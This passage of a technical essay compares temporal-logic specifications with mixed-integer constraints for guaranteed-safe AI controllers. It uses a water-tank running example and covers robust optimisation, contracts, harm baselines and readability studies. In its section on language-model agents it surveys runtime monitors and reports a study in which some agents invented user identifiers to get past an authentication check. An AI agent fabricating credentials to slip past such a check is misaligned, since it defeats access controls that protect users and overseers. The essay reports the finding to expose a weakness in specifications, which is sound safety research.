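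One constraint problem is enough to check a fixed controller. The engineer encodes the negation of the requirement and has the solver search for a disturbance that satisfies it. For h_0 = 7.5, the solver finds a violation at w = 1, which gives a level of 8.5. If the problem has no solution, no disturbance within the limits can cause a violation.

Choosing a plan that works for every disturbance is harder, and is the subject of robust optimisation, a field of operations research. The basic method replaces each inequality with its worst case, as in h_0 ≤ 7. When the disturbances form a bounded polyhedron and enter a constraint linearly, Farkas' lemma again turns infinitely many inequalities into finitely many.

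An "or" in the formula complicates this method. Every level satisfies "h_1 at most 8 or h_1 at least 8", so every h_0 should be acceptable. But if the binary variable must choose an alternative before w is known, the worst-case constraints become "h_0 at most 7 or h_0 at least 9" and wrongly reject h_0 = 8. Binary variables that only record which alternative makes the formula true must therefore be allowed to depend on the disturbance, even if the plan is not.

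Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as a disturbance of this kind. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them. This avoids needing an accurate predictive model of people. But a set broad enough to be realistic may include behaviour that no controller could guard against, such as someone deliberately breaking the valve.

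### When the plan can react

Fixed plans are often too weak, because a controller can measure the effect of one disturbance before the next arrives. Suppose the tank starts at 5 and must be between 4 and 6 at step 2. The controller adds u_0 and then u_1 to the level, each between −2 and 2, and the disturbances w_0 and w_1 are each between −1 and 1:

- h_1 = 5 + u_0 + w_0
- h_2 = h_1 + u_1 + w_1

No fixed choice of u_0 and u_1 works, because the disturbances together can spread h_2 over a range of width 4, while the permitted band has width 2. A controller that reads h_1 can set u_0 = 0 and u_1 = 5 − h_1. Then h_2 = 5 + w_1, which always lies in the band.

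The unknown is now a rule instead of a list of numbers, and the quantifiers alternate. With two steps, there must be a u_0 such that for every w_0 there is a u_1 such that for every w_1 the requirement holds. If each disturbance can take only finitely many values, a single constraint problem can still express this, with a separate copy of each decision for every disturbance history that could precede it. With two possible values per step and 24 steps, the problem needs 16,777,215 copies in total.

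An approach from operations research that takes less computation restricts the form of the rule, for example to u_1 = a + b w_0, and solves for a and b. The worst-case method then applies, and in this example a = 0 and b = −1 work. This restriction can miss solutions, and it does not suit a valve that is either open or shut. With 0-1 decisions and any number of alternations, the problem is PSPACE-hard, because it includes every Boolean formula with alternating quantifiers. As with LTL satisfiability, a polynomial-time translation into ordinary mixed-integer constraints would imply NP = PSPACE.

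Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid listing every disturbance by using counterexample-guided synthesis. Their method alternates between two constraint problems:

1. Find a plan that satisfies the formula for every disturbance on a list.
2. Find a disturbance that makes this plan violate the formula, and add it to the list. If there is none, stop.

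In the earlier example, h_1 = h_0 + w, a planner maximizing h_0 chooses h_0 = 8 when only w = 0 is on the list. Solving the second problem then gives w = 1, which raises the level to 9. With both disturbances on the list, the planner chooses h_0 = 7, and no disturbance can push the level above 8. These two rounds give the same limit on h_0 as the worst-case calculation.

If the first problem has no solution, no fixed plan works for every disturbance. In the band example, no fixed plan works both when the two disturbances are 1 and when they are −1, although a controller that reacts to them succeeds. Raman and colleagues run their method inside model predictive control, so their controller reacts by replanning. But each planning problem doesn't account for later replanning, so it may have no solution even when the controller could handle the situation.

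The 2024 thesis proposes a similar loop for training neural controllers, in which the verifier's counterexamples become extra training data. Neither loop depends on temporal logic, and both would work equally well with requirements written directly as constraints.

Temporal logic contributes more to reactive synthesis, which builds a reactive controller directly from a model and a formula. The algorithms typically turn the formula into an automaton and solve a game between the controller and its environment, so they need no horizon. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, explains that these methods produce policies that are correct by design, but that they need explicit, finite models and exhaustive exploration of large state spaces. This makes them impractical for the open-ended settings where machine learning does best.

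### Between the samples

A constraint system for the tank contains the levels only at whole-numbered steps. Suppose the level between steps 0 and 1 is h(t) = 7.5 + 4t(1 − t). The level is 7.5 at both steps, so the encoding of "always h at most 8" accepts it, even though it reaches 8.5 halfway between them.

STL can state the stronger requirement because Maler and Nickovic defined it for continuous signals. Under that definition, "always h at most 8 within 0 to 1" is false for this trajectory, so the formula is correct. The error arises when software replaces continuous time with samples.

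A safety margin can repair the encoding. If the second derivative of the level never exceeds K in absolute value and the samples are Δ apart, the level between two samples can exceed the higher of the two sampled levels by at most KΔ²/8. Here K is 8 and Δ is 1, so the excess is at most 1, and keeping the level at or below 7 at every sample keeps it at or below 8 throughout. With ten samples per time unit, the excess is at most 0.01, so a limit of 7.99 is enough. The constraints with the margin are still linear, but they reject some safe plans.

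The constraints for the exclusive version of "until" allow the level to pass 8 between two samples before the valve opens. An engineer can guarantee the formula in continuous time by using the inclusive version with the lower limit. The level then stays at or below 8 at every moment up to the sample at which the valve is open.

Both ARIA theses also list barrier functions among the certificates to support. A barrier function is a function of the system's state whose value cannot cross a given threshold as the system runs. For example, if a tank's level is falling whenever it equals 8, a level that starts below 8 can never rise past 8. Like a ranking function, a barrier function needs no horizon, and it also covers every instant between samples.

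### Bounds on probability

Worst-case reasoning fails if a disturbance has no upper limit. Suppose w has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. No h_0 guarantees a next level of at most 8, because w could be arbitrarily large. Operations researchers would use a chance constraint, which has to hold with a given probability. For a probability of 99 per cent, the constraint is h_0 ≤ 8 − 2.33 × 0.5, or about 6.84, so the problem remains linear.

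Over many steps, a probability limit on each step is weaker than the same limit on all steps together. If a tank has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its limit at each of 24 steps, independently, it has a 21 per cent chance of exceeding it at least once. Operations researchers call a limit on each step an individual chance constraint and a limit on all steps together a joint chance constraint. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) places its probability operator in front of a temporal formula, so "with probability at least 0.99, always h at most 8 within 0 to 23" is a joint constraint. A simple way to enforce it is to limit the failure probability at each step to 1 in 2,400. The probability of at least one failure is then at most 1 per cent, whether or not the failures are independent.

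PCTL can also nest probabilities, which ordinary chance constraints cannot do. Suppose a system must always be able to shut down safely with probability at least 0.999. After an hour, it is in state A with probability 0.998 and in state B otherwise. Shutdown always succeeds from A, but only half the time from B. Averaged over the two states, the probability of a successful shutdown after an hour is 0.999, which meets the threshold. But the requirement fails, because the nested operator applies to each state the system can reach, and the probability from B is only 0.5.

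For models with finitely many states, software checks such formulas with linear equations or linear programs. Suppose that at each step a tank in normal operation stays normal with probability 0.90, finishes its job safely with probability 0.09, and becomes too full with probability 0.01. A tank that is too full then overflows with probability 0.2 and otherwise drains safely. Let x be the probability that a tank in normal operation eventually overflows. Then:

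- x = 0.90x + 0.01 × 0.2

The solution is x = 0.02. There is one unknown for each state and none for any time step, so the answer covers unlimited time, as do the linear programs for ranking functions. If a controller can choose between actions, each action adds an inequality, and a linear program finds the best or worst probability. This is also why Dalrymple and colleagues can offer linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching given states as an alternative to PCTL. "Reaching" a state means "eventually" being in it, so such inequalities cover many useful requirements without any other temporal operator.

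The probabilities may be uncertain. If the overflow probability of a tank that is too full could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, then x lies between 0.01 and 0.03, and a cautious verifier would report 0.03. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models allow for this by returning sets of distributions. The corresponding method in operations research is distributionally robust optimisation. An agent that does not know the probabilities has to learn them, and Delgrange reports that learning with standard LTL objectives is intractable in general. He recommends logics that give less weight to later events, because an agent can learn efficiently with some of them.

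Errors in the model limit every such guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof over n steps then shows only that the property holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and one step per second, this bound is 92 per cent after a day and 42 per cent after ten days. It falls towards zero as the horizon grows, so under this assumption a proof for unlimited time supports no real-world guarantee for unlimited time, even if the requirement is written in temporal logic.

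### Harm compared with doing nothing

The harm bound in the 2024 thesis compares two runs of the world, one with the AI controller and one in which it does nothing. Both runs have the same values for everything unknown, such as the weather. Suppose four inflow patterns are equally likely:

| Inflow | With the controller | With the valve left alone | Harm relative to doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
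| Dry | no overflow | no overflow | no |
| Steady | no overflow | no overflow | no |
| Wet | overflow | no overflow | yes |
| Storm | no overflow | overflow | no |

In one pattern out of four, the controller causes an overflow that would not otherwise have happened. Comparing the overflow probabilities does not reveal this, because the tank overflows with probability 25 per cent either way. If the controller's overflow occurred in the storm instead, the two probabilities would stay the same, but the relative harm would be zero. No formula about either run alone can distinguish these cases, and neither can a pair of PCTL formulas, one for each run.

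Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow specifications to include counterfactual queries and hyperproperties, which are properties of sets of trajectories. An engineer can also put two copies of the tank in one model, with the same inflow and separate levels h and g. The event to avoid is "eventually h above 8, and always g at most 8", which is an ordinary temporal formula over the combined state. Mixed-integer constraints can also encode this formula, except for the boundary case of the strict inequality h > 8.

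Operations researchers already compare policies this way in simulations and call the technique common random numbers. If the baseline is to do nothing, its run involves no decisions, so the engineer can simulate it in advance for each sampled inflow and treat the result as data. For a fixed controller, about 30,000 independent pairs of runs with no cases of relative harm would support the bound of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, if the simulator is accurate.

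The choice of baseline matters more than the choice between logic and constraints. The 2024 formula counts any person who suffers harm with the controller but would have been unharmed without it. An ambulance dispatcher that saves a hundred people by sending vehicles elsewhere violates the bound if the change predictably harms one other person. The formula can also be far too lenient. If a power grid would black out without its controller, the formula doesn't count anyone whom the blackout would harm, so the controller could harm them in the same way without violating the bound.

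Dalrymple and colleagues give a definition of harm in an appendix that suits the grid example better. It assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for what is normal in the context. An action causes harm if its outcome falls below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. Suppose normal supply, the default, has utility 0.9, the blackout that would follow from doing nothing has 0.1, the controller's actual choice has 0.4 and another available choice has 0.8. The controller has caused harm, although doing nothing would have been worse. Someone still has to choose the default, and the paper calls the definition only a starting point.

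### Which applications have a horizon?

The 2024 thesis set out hopes for early demonstrations in balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating mobile-network capacity. Operations researchers have worked on such problems for decades, and many of them have a finite horizon. Ammann keeps them as later targets but focuses first on cybersecurity, where programs and protocols usually have to work for as long as anyone runs them. The change therefore moves the programme towards problems for which fixing the number of time steps is a poor way to start.

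The applications in the two theses and in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues divide roughly as follows:

| Application | Horizon | Main further demands | Natural starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily power dispatch, delivery routes, construction schedules | set by the plan | uncertain demand and delays | mixed-integer constraints with worst cases or chance constraints |
| Clinical-trial design | set by the trial | probability | chance constraints |
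| Grid stabilisation, medical devices, industrial control | none | disturbances, reactions, continuous time | temporal formulas with certificates |
| Consensus and cryptographic protocols | none | every order of messages, attackers, secrecy | temporal formulas and hyperproperties |
| Operating-system kernels, compilers, translated code | none | every input, comparison of two programs | program proofs |
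| Screening of DNA orders | no time steps | predicting which sequences are dangerous | a model of biology |

The table classes secrecy as a hyperproperty because secrecy involves comparing runs. An outsider should not be able to distinguish two runs that differ only in a password.

The kernels and compilers show that a guarantee without a horizon does not need temporal logic. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers when used in real systems, including a manned helicopter. Its central proof uses higher-order logic to show that the code behaves according to an abstract description of the kernel.

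Only one of the eight examples given by Dalrymple and colleagues, on self-driving cars, mentions temporal logic. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, in which each rule can be a temporal formula, a cost function, a bound on a probability or an automaton. Lexicographic optimisation, a technique from operations research, similarly satisfies goals in order of importance. In another example, a medical assistant, the specification includes precise diagnosis and effective treatment recommendations. The difficulty there is defining "precise" and "effective", and neither temporal operators nor inequalities help with that.

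Even a natural horizon can cause problems at its end. A dispatch plan for one day tends to empty the batteries by midnight, because stored energy has no value in the model after the last step. Modellers add a constraint on the final charge to prevent this.

For AI systems that run permanently, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limited deployment periods, after each of which the system must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. This shortens the horizon the verifier must cover. But the safe mode must remain safe for as long as it lasts, and switching the system off is not always safe. The paper gives the example of disabling the controller of a moving car.

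In the 2024 thesis's version of this idea, a verifier checks before each action that a backup controller could still bring the system to a safe region afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can reach the safe region. By induction, the system stays safe indefinitely even though each check looks only a limited distance ahead, provided there is a region in which the backup can keep the system safe forever. If each check allows a small probability of failure, those probabilities accumulate.

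### Plans by language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model carries out a task as a sequence of actions, such as looking up an account or sending a payment. The number of actions is finite but often unknown in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour for such agents. Temporal logic is the formal basis of 13 of them, more than any other method. The survey evaluates temporal logic formulas on finite sequences.

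A typical requirement is that authentication must come before access to data. In temporal logic, this is "no access until authentication", with until in Wolper's sense, so that a plan with neither action passes. As constraints, let a_t be 1 if the agent accesses data at step t and b_t be 1 if it authenticates there:

- a_t ≤ b_0 + … + b_{t−1}, for every step t

The verified systems in the survey handle 5 to 30 actions, so this rule needs at most 30 inequalities. For systems of that size, expressive power is not a reason to prefer the formula over the inequalities.

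The formula has an advantage when the agent chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last. A monitor for this rule needs to store only one fact, whether authentication has happened, to enforce the rule on a run of any length. Software can derive such a monitor from any LTL safety formula. Agent-C, one of the systems in the survey, checks temporal rules with a solver while the model is writing each action, so it can steer the model to a permitted alternative. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task-completion score from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

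Although language models behave randomly, only one of the 38 studies is based on probability. Its system, ProbGuard, fits a Markov chain to recorded runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent.

Enforcing rules on single actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer transactions in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. The finding has not yet been replicated, but it shows a weakness in the rule above. If b_t becomes 1 whenever the check accepts an identifier, a run with an invented identifier satisfies both the temporal formula and the inequalities.

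## Are temporal specifications easier to combine than constraint systems?

A system rarely has only one requirement, such as "no access until authentication". Different teams specify different components, and someone has to combine the requirements, add exceptions and check them against each other. In temporal logic, they can do this with "and", "or" and "not". Combining constraint systems with "and" is about as easy, "or" takes a little more work, and "not" can be hard.

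### "And" and "or"

An engineer can impose two constraint systems at once by putting both lists in one file, as long as the lists don't use the same names for different binaries. Suppose a second team encodes "h at most 10 until the alarm sounds" and also calls its binaries z_0 to z_3. In the merged file, z_2 = 1 would force the valve to be fully open and the alarm to sound at the same step. The solver would then reject every plan in which the two never coincide, although neither team required them to. Renaming one set of binaries fixes the problem.

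"Or" needs a new binary. Suppose the tank may either satisfy the running formula or keep its level at 6 or below throughout. Let y be 1 if the plan relies on the formula and 0 if it relies on the lower limit:

- z_0 + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 = y (instead of 1)
- h_t ≤ 6 + 6y, for t = 0, 1, 2, 3

The other tank constraints stay as they are. If y is 1, the original encoding applies and the new limit is 12, which excludes nothing. If y is 0, every z_k is 0, which switches off the original limits, and the level has to stay at 6 or below.

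### Negating the tank formula

The tank encoding is one-sided, which means that setting z_k to 1 imposes conditions on the trajectory but setting it to 0 imposes none. Two obvious ways to negate the encoding therefore fail:

- Replacing each z_k with 1 − z_k only relabels the choices, so the system accepts the same trajectories as before.
- Requiring the z_k to sum to 0 switches off every limit, so the system accepts all trajectories, including those that satisfy the formula.

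The formula itself gives the right answer. It requires that for some k from 0 to 3, v_k is at least 1 and every earlier h_j is at most 8. Negation exchanges "some" with "every" and "and" with "or", and reverses the inequalities:

- for every k from 0 to 3, v_k is below 1 or some earlier h_j is above 8.

No level comes before step 0, so v_0 must be below 1. To encode the rest, let a_k = 1 force the valve to be less than fully open at step k, and let b_j = 1 force the level above 8 at step j. With a small margin ε for the strict inequalities, the constraints are:

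- v_k ≤ 1 − ε a_k, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3
- h_j ≥ (8 + ε) b_j, for j = 0, 1, 2
- a_k + (the sum of b_j over all j less than k) ≥ 1, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The levels 7, 9, 7, 7 with the valve fully open at steps 2 and 3 violate the formula, and setting a_0, a_1 and b_1 to 1 satisfies the new system. The formula holds for the levels 7, 7, 9, 9 with the valve fully open only at step 2. In that case, the last constraint for k = 2 fails because a_2, b_0 and b_1 must all be 0.

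If an engineer dropped the margin and wrote "at most 1" for "below 1", a_k could always be 1, and every trajectory would count as a violation. With the margin, the system misses a valve that stops at an opening between 1 − ε and 1. This is easier to handle if "fully open" is defined as at least 0.99, because the engineer can then search for openings of at most 0.99 and treat a violation at exactly 0.99 as a false alarm.

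None of these constraints comes from the original encoding. The recursive encoding by Raman and colleagues needs no such rewriting because its truth variables are two-sided, so a 0 means the subformula is false. To negate the whole formula, an engineer changes the final constraint so that the formula's variable at step 0 equals 0 instead of 1.

The difference is whether the trajectory determines the extra variables. It determines the truth variables and would determine an accumulator for energy, but it does not determine the z_k. If the valve is fully open at steps 2 and 3 and the level stays low, the solver may set either z_2 or z_3 to 1. A trajectory violates the formula only if every choice of the z_k fails, but a constraint system can express only that some choice works.

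### Does the complement always exist?

The complement of a set of trajectories contains all the trajectories outside it. *Mixed-integer bilevel representability* considers sets that mixed-integer constraints with rational coefficients can describe when strict inequalities are also allowed. It proves that the family of finite unions of such sets is closed under union, intersection and complement, so applying "or", "and" or "not" to members of the family always gives another member.

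Both extensions of ordinary mixed-integer constraints are necessary. The complement of "h at most 8" is "h above 8", which is a strict inequality. If h has no physical limits, the complement of "h between 0 and 12" has two pieces that extend forever in opposite directions, and no single mixed-integer system can describe both. When quantities have fixed bounds, only the strict inequalities remain a problem.

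The complement can be hard to find even though it exists. Without the formula, one could list the four polyhedra that the tank encoding describes and pick one inequality from each to violate. The polyhedra have 1, 2, 3 and 4 inequalities besides the physical limits, so there are 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations. This number grows quickly with the horizon, whereas the formula leads to the short system above.

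There is probably no fast method for negating every constraint system. A system that constrains only its binary variables, and not the trajectory, accepts every trajectory if those constraints have a solution and none otherwise. Its complement accepts a trajectory exactly when the constraints have no solution. If a polynomial-time method could negate every such system, every unsolvable set of constraints on binary variables would have a short proof of unsolvability. This would imply NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. Temporal formulas avoid this difficulty because they have no hidden variables to choose.

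### Where engineers need "not"

Three common tasks depend on negation:

- **Finding a counterexample.** Checking a fixed controller and counterexample-guided synthesis both involve a search for a trajectory that satisfies the negated requirement.
- **Stating a condition.** "If A then G" means "not A, or G".
- **Comparing specifications.** One specification implies another if no trajectory satisfies the first and the negation of the second.

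For example, suppose a colleague proposes "h at most 7 until v reaches 1, within 0 to 2" and claims that it is at least as strict as the tank formula. An engineer can check this by encoding the proposal in the usual one-sided way and adding the negated tank constraints. The proposal requires that the valve is fully open at some step k, no later than 2, and that every earlier level is at most 7. The negated constraint for that k requires that the valve is not fully open at k or that an earlier level is above 8. The solver therefore finds no solution, which confirms the claim.

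This comparison requires negating only one of the two specifications. One-sided encodings are enough if the engineer knows in advance which specification to negate. They become a burden when a requirement passes between teams that use it in different ways, as happens with contracts.

### A contract for the pump and the tank

A contract splits a component's specification into an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that the component gives when the assumption holds. Suppose different suppliers build the pump and the tank, and let q_t be the inflow at step t:

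| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | supply voltage always between 220 and 240 | always q at most 1 within 0 to 2 |
| Tank | always q at most 1 within 0 to 2 | h at most 8 until v reaches 1, within 0 to 3 |

The tank starts at a level of 5 or below. Its controller keeps the valve shut until step 3 and then opens it fully. While the valve is shut, each level equals the previous level plus the inflow.

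The tank's supplier must show that the tank meets its contract, and can do so by searching for a trajectory that satisfies both the assumption and the negated guarantee. The levels at steps 0, 1 and 2 are at most 5, 6 and 7. The negated constraint for k = 3 requires one of these levels to be above 8, because the valve is fully open at step 3. The search therefore finds no such trajectory.

Whoever assembles the system has to check that the pump's guarantee implies the tank's assumption. Here the two are identical, so the check is trivial. The assembled system assumes only the voltage range and guarantees the tank formula. Showing this does not require combining detailed models of the pump and the tank.

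The same idea applies to replacement parts. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines when one contract refines another. The new contract must accept every environment that the old one accepts, and every component that meets the new contract must also meet the old one. For example, a new pump might work between 200 and 250 volts and guarantee an inflow of at most 0.8. Its contract refines the old pump's, so the engineer can install it without analysing the tank again.

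Contracts can also reject parts that would be safe. A pump that delivers 2 units at step 0 and nothing afterwards violates the tank's assumption, but the level would never exceed 7. The weakest assumption that works for this tank is q_0 + q_1 ≤ 3, because the level at step 2 can reach 5 + q_0 + q_1. This assumption is a single linear constraint, but by the triangle argument, no STL formula over the inflow can express it.

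### Contracts written as linear inequalities

Contracts can be written without temporal logic. Incer and colleagues present a software tool called Pacti, in which a contract is a list of assumptions and a list of guarantees, all written as linear inequalities. The assumptions may involve only a component's inputs, but the guarantees may also involve its outputs.

Their example of composition connects two components in series. The first has input i and output o, assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second has input o and output p, assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees p ≤ o. The system has to assume i ≤ 1 to ensure that o ≤ 1, and it can then guarantee p ≤ i. Pacti computes this contract, which omits the internal signal o.

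Pacti can also divide one contract by another, which gives the specification of a missing part. Suppose the system must guarantee p ≤ 2i + 1 whenever i ≤ 1, and an existing component guarantees o ≤ 2i whenever i ≤ 2. The missing component must guarantee p ≤ o + 1 whenever o ≤ 2. The same reasoning gives the condition q_0 + q_1 ≤ 3 for the pump.

The general definitions of these operations contain negations. A component meets its contract if its behaviour satisfies "if A then G", which includes "not A". Incer and colleagues avoid most of the resulting complexity in two ways. For composition and division, they return a contract that is simpler than the exact answer but still safe to use. For refinement, they prove that the contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) exactly when both of these conditions hold:

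- A′ implies A;
- A′ and G together imply G′.

Neither condition contains "not". One list of inequalities implies another if no point that satisfies the first list violates any inequality in the second. A linear program can check each inequality in the second list by finding its largest violation among those points. For the new pump, the largest inflow is 0.8, so the old limit of 1 holds. Checking the inequalities one at a time avoids the "or" that negating the whole list would produce.

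The tank's guarantee does not fit this format, because an until formula is not a list of linear inequalities. The supplier could instead promise one of the formula's four alternatives, namely that the valve is fully open at step 3 and the level is at most 8 at steps 0 to 2. The current controller meets this condition. A replacement that opened the valve only at step 2 would violate it, although it could still satisfy the until formula.

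Linear contracts can still describe a process over time. Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, used Pacti to plan a small spacecraft's approach to an asteroid. They wrote a separate contract for each task, such as charging the battery, observing the asteroid or sending data to Earth. Composing the contracts in order produced bounds on quantities such as the battery charge at each stage. They also computed how imprecise the components of an aircraft's fuel and cooling system could be without breaking the temperature limits. In these experiments, Pacti gave designers feedback in less than three seconds, which is fast enough for interactive work but doesn't show how Pacti compares with temporal-logic tools on the same designs.

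Tools for temporal contracts also exist. OCRA checks whether one contract refines another in linear temporal logic, and AGREE does the same in a past-time version of that logic. According to Incer and colleagues, such tools offer limited support for computing the contract of a whole system or of a missing component. Engineers mostly have to propose a contract and let the tool check it.

One reason may be that hiding internal signals is harder in temporal logic. Eliminating a variable from a list of linear inequalities always gives another such list, though it may be longer. LTL has no corresponding property. For example, it can express the even-step requirement only with the help of the alternating signal s. In a mixed-integer system, the engineer can hide any variable by no longer counting it as part of the trajectory, but each variable hidden this way can make a later negation harder.

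### ARIA's work on composition

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme takes a more general approach to combining specifications. Its *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) called for specifications and proofs that are expressive and compositional. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann bets on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The aim is to build a common foundation for many modelling languages, with operators for composing models and a library of results about when properties still hold after composition. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) supplies part of the theory. It treats a pattern of connections as a mathematical object separate from the systems it connects.

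Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, apply this theory to contracts, with ARIA funding. They describe a component by its states, a rule for updating the state after each input, and an output that depends on the state. To certify it, an engineer chooses a set of safe states and checks two conditions:

- from a safe state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state;
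- in every safe state, the output meets the guarantee.

The connections need a separate check. For a pump that feeds a tank, the assumption about the whole system must imply the pump's assumption. The system assumption and the pump's guarantee must together imply the tank's assumption, and the two components' guarantees must together imply the guarantee for the whole system. Capucci and Myers prove that if the components and the connections pass their checks, so does the assembled system. The components' states do not appear in the connection check, so it remains valid for any other pump with the same contract.

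Capucci and Myers's method also allows feedback. Suppose the pump keeps its inflow low only while the level is safe, and the tank keeps its level safe only while the inflow is low. Pacti does not compose two components whose assumptions depend on each other in this way, because the argument looks circular. In Capucci and Myers's method, each output depends only on the current state. If both components start in safe states, their first outputs satisfy each other's assumptions, which keeps both safe at the next step, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

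For continuous systems, a Lyapunov function replaces the set of safe states. It measures how far the system is from equilibrium and falls as the system settles. The contracts then contain numbers instead of true-or-false conditions. Each connection uses up some slack, and the assembled system is stable only if enough remains.

None of this uses temporal operators. The true-or-false version covers only requirements of the form "the state is always safe". An engineer can often put a bounded formula into this form by adding memory to the state. For the tank, the condition at every step t from 0 to 3 is "the valve has been fully open by now, or h is at most 8 and t is less than 3". Capucci and Myers leave general temporal properties and practical software to future work. They propose using supermartingale certificates for the temporal properties. ARIA also funds a project by Mirco Giacobbe on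 such certificates for temporal logic.

### How much of this needs temporal logic?

Over a fixed horizon, very little of the gain depends on temporal logic itself. The derivation of the negated tank formula used only "some k" and "every earlier j". An operations researcher who records the requirement in those words before encoding it, as Hooker advises, can negate it, compare it with other requirements and put it in a contract. These tasks are harder for anyone who keeps only the one-sided inequalities, including an engineer who generated them from a temporal formula and then lost the formula. Most of the gain therefore comes from storing a structured specification separately from its encoding. Temporal logic encourages this practice because its users have to write the formula before software can translate it.

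Temporal logic contributes more when a contract has no fixed time horizon. For example, the fairness condition on the valve's network can be the network's guarantee in one contract and the valve controller's assumption in another. LTL can express both, but constraints over a fixed horizon cannot. Software can then check that the guarantee implies the assumption.

Engineers can also use both notations in one design. Incer and colleagues consider a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. A temporal formula specifies what the car must do if a pedestrian is there, and the system contract requires the car to satisfy it with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10. The controller guarantees a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622, where r is the rate at which the camera software correctly detects pedestrians. Dividing the system contract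 by the controller's contract gives a minimum detection rate of about 96 per cent at distance 1 and 71 per cent at distance 5. The division treats the probability as an ordinary number, so the engineers could change the temporal formula, measure the controller again and repeat the calculation.

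## Do people understand temporal formulas well enough to check them?

Combining specifications correctly does not help if one of them permits something nobody wants. Software can prove that a controller satisfies a formula, but a person has to judge whether the formula describes the right behaviour. Ammann expects people to keep making this judgement even after machines do the proofs, so guaranteed-safe AI needs specifications that people can check.

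Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited social science research in support. None had tested whether anyone except its own authors could interpret the formulas.

### Does the formula guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems). Each question showed a map for a game of capture the flag, in which a blue robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots that never move. An STL specification restricted the blue robot's route. Participants chose one of three answers:

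- every route that satisfies the specification wins;
- no route satisfies the specification;
- some route satisfies the specification but loses.

For example, if a specification requires the robot to reach the flag and return home but does not require it to avoid a red robot, the third answer is correct.

Participants earned more money for correct answers, but on average they got only 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33 per cent. Because half of the specifications were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

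The participants tended to approve specifications. More often than not, they judged the valid ones correctly and misjudged those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning route. That would be enough for planning, but a guarantee has to cover every route, so an auditor who stopped there would miss failures on the others.

Some questions showed the raw formula, others indented English with one condition per line, and others a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the low scores. The complexity of the specification had no significant effect either. This is weak evidence that long specifications are as easy to check as short ones, because the longest had only 49 symbols and errors rose slightly with complexity.

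Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 who claimed familiarity were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The experiment tested both whether people could read the formula and whether they could then search the map for a losing route. They would have faced the same search if the specification had been a list of inequalities. Software could do the search in this game because winning is easy to define, but a person has to do it when nobody has managed to write down what counts as success.

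### Asking people to show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better if they had to draw routes before answering. The 55 participants saw a similar game and judged each specification valid or invalid. A control group answered without drawing. Two other groups first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

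| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing nearly doubled the time, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. But the experiment was too small to show that drawing does not help. Each group had about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, and scores varied by about 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed even a 10-point improvement.

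Some participants understood what the formula allowed but still gave the wrong answer. When a specification was invalid, the routes drawn with wrong answers satisfied it more often than those drawn with right answers. A person could draw three allowed routes that win and never notice a fourth that is also allowed but loses. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest studying people who look for such cases professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers. They also suggest that software could use STL's margins to find routes that barely satisfy the specification and show them to the auditor.

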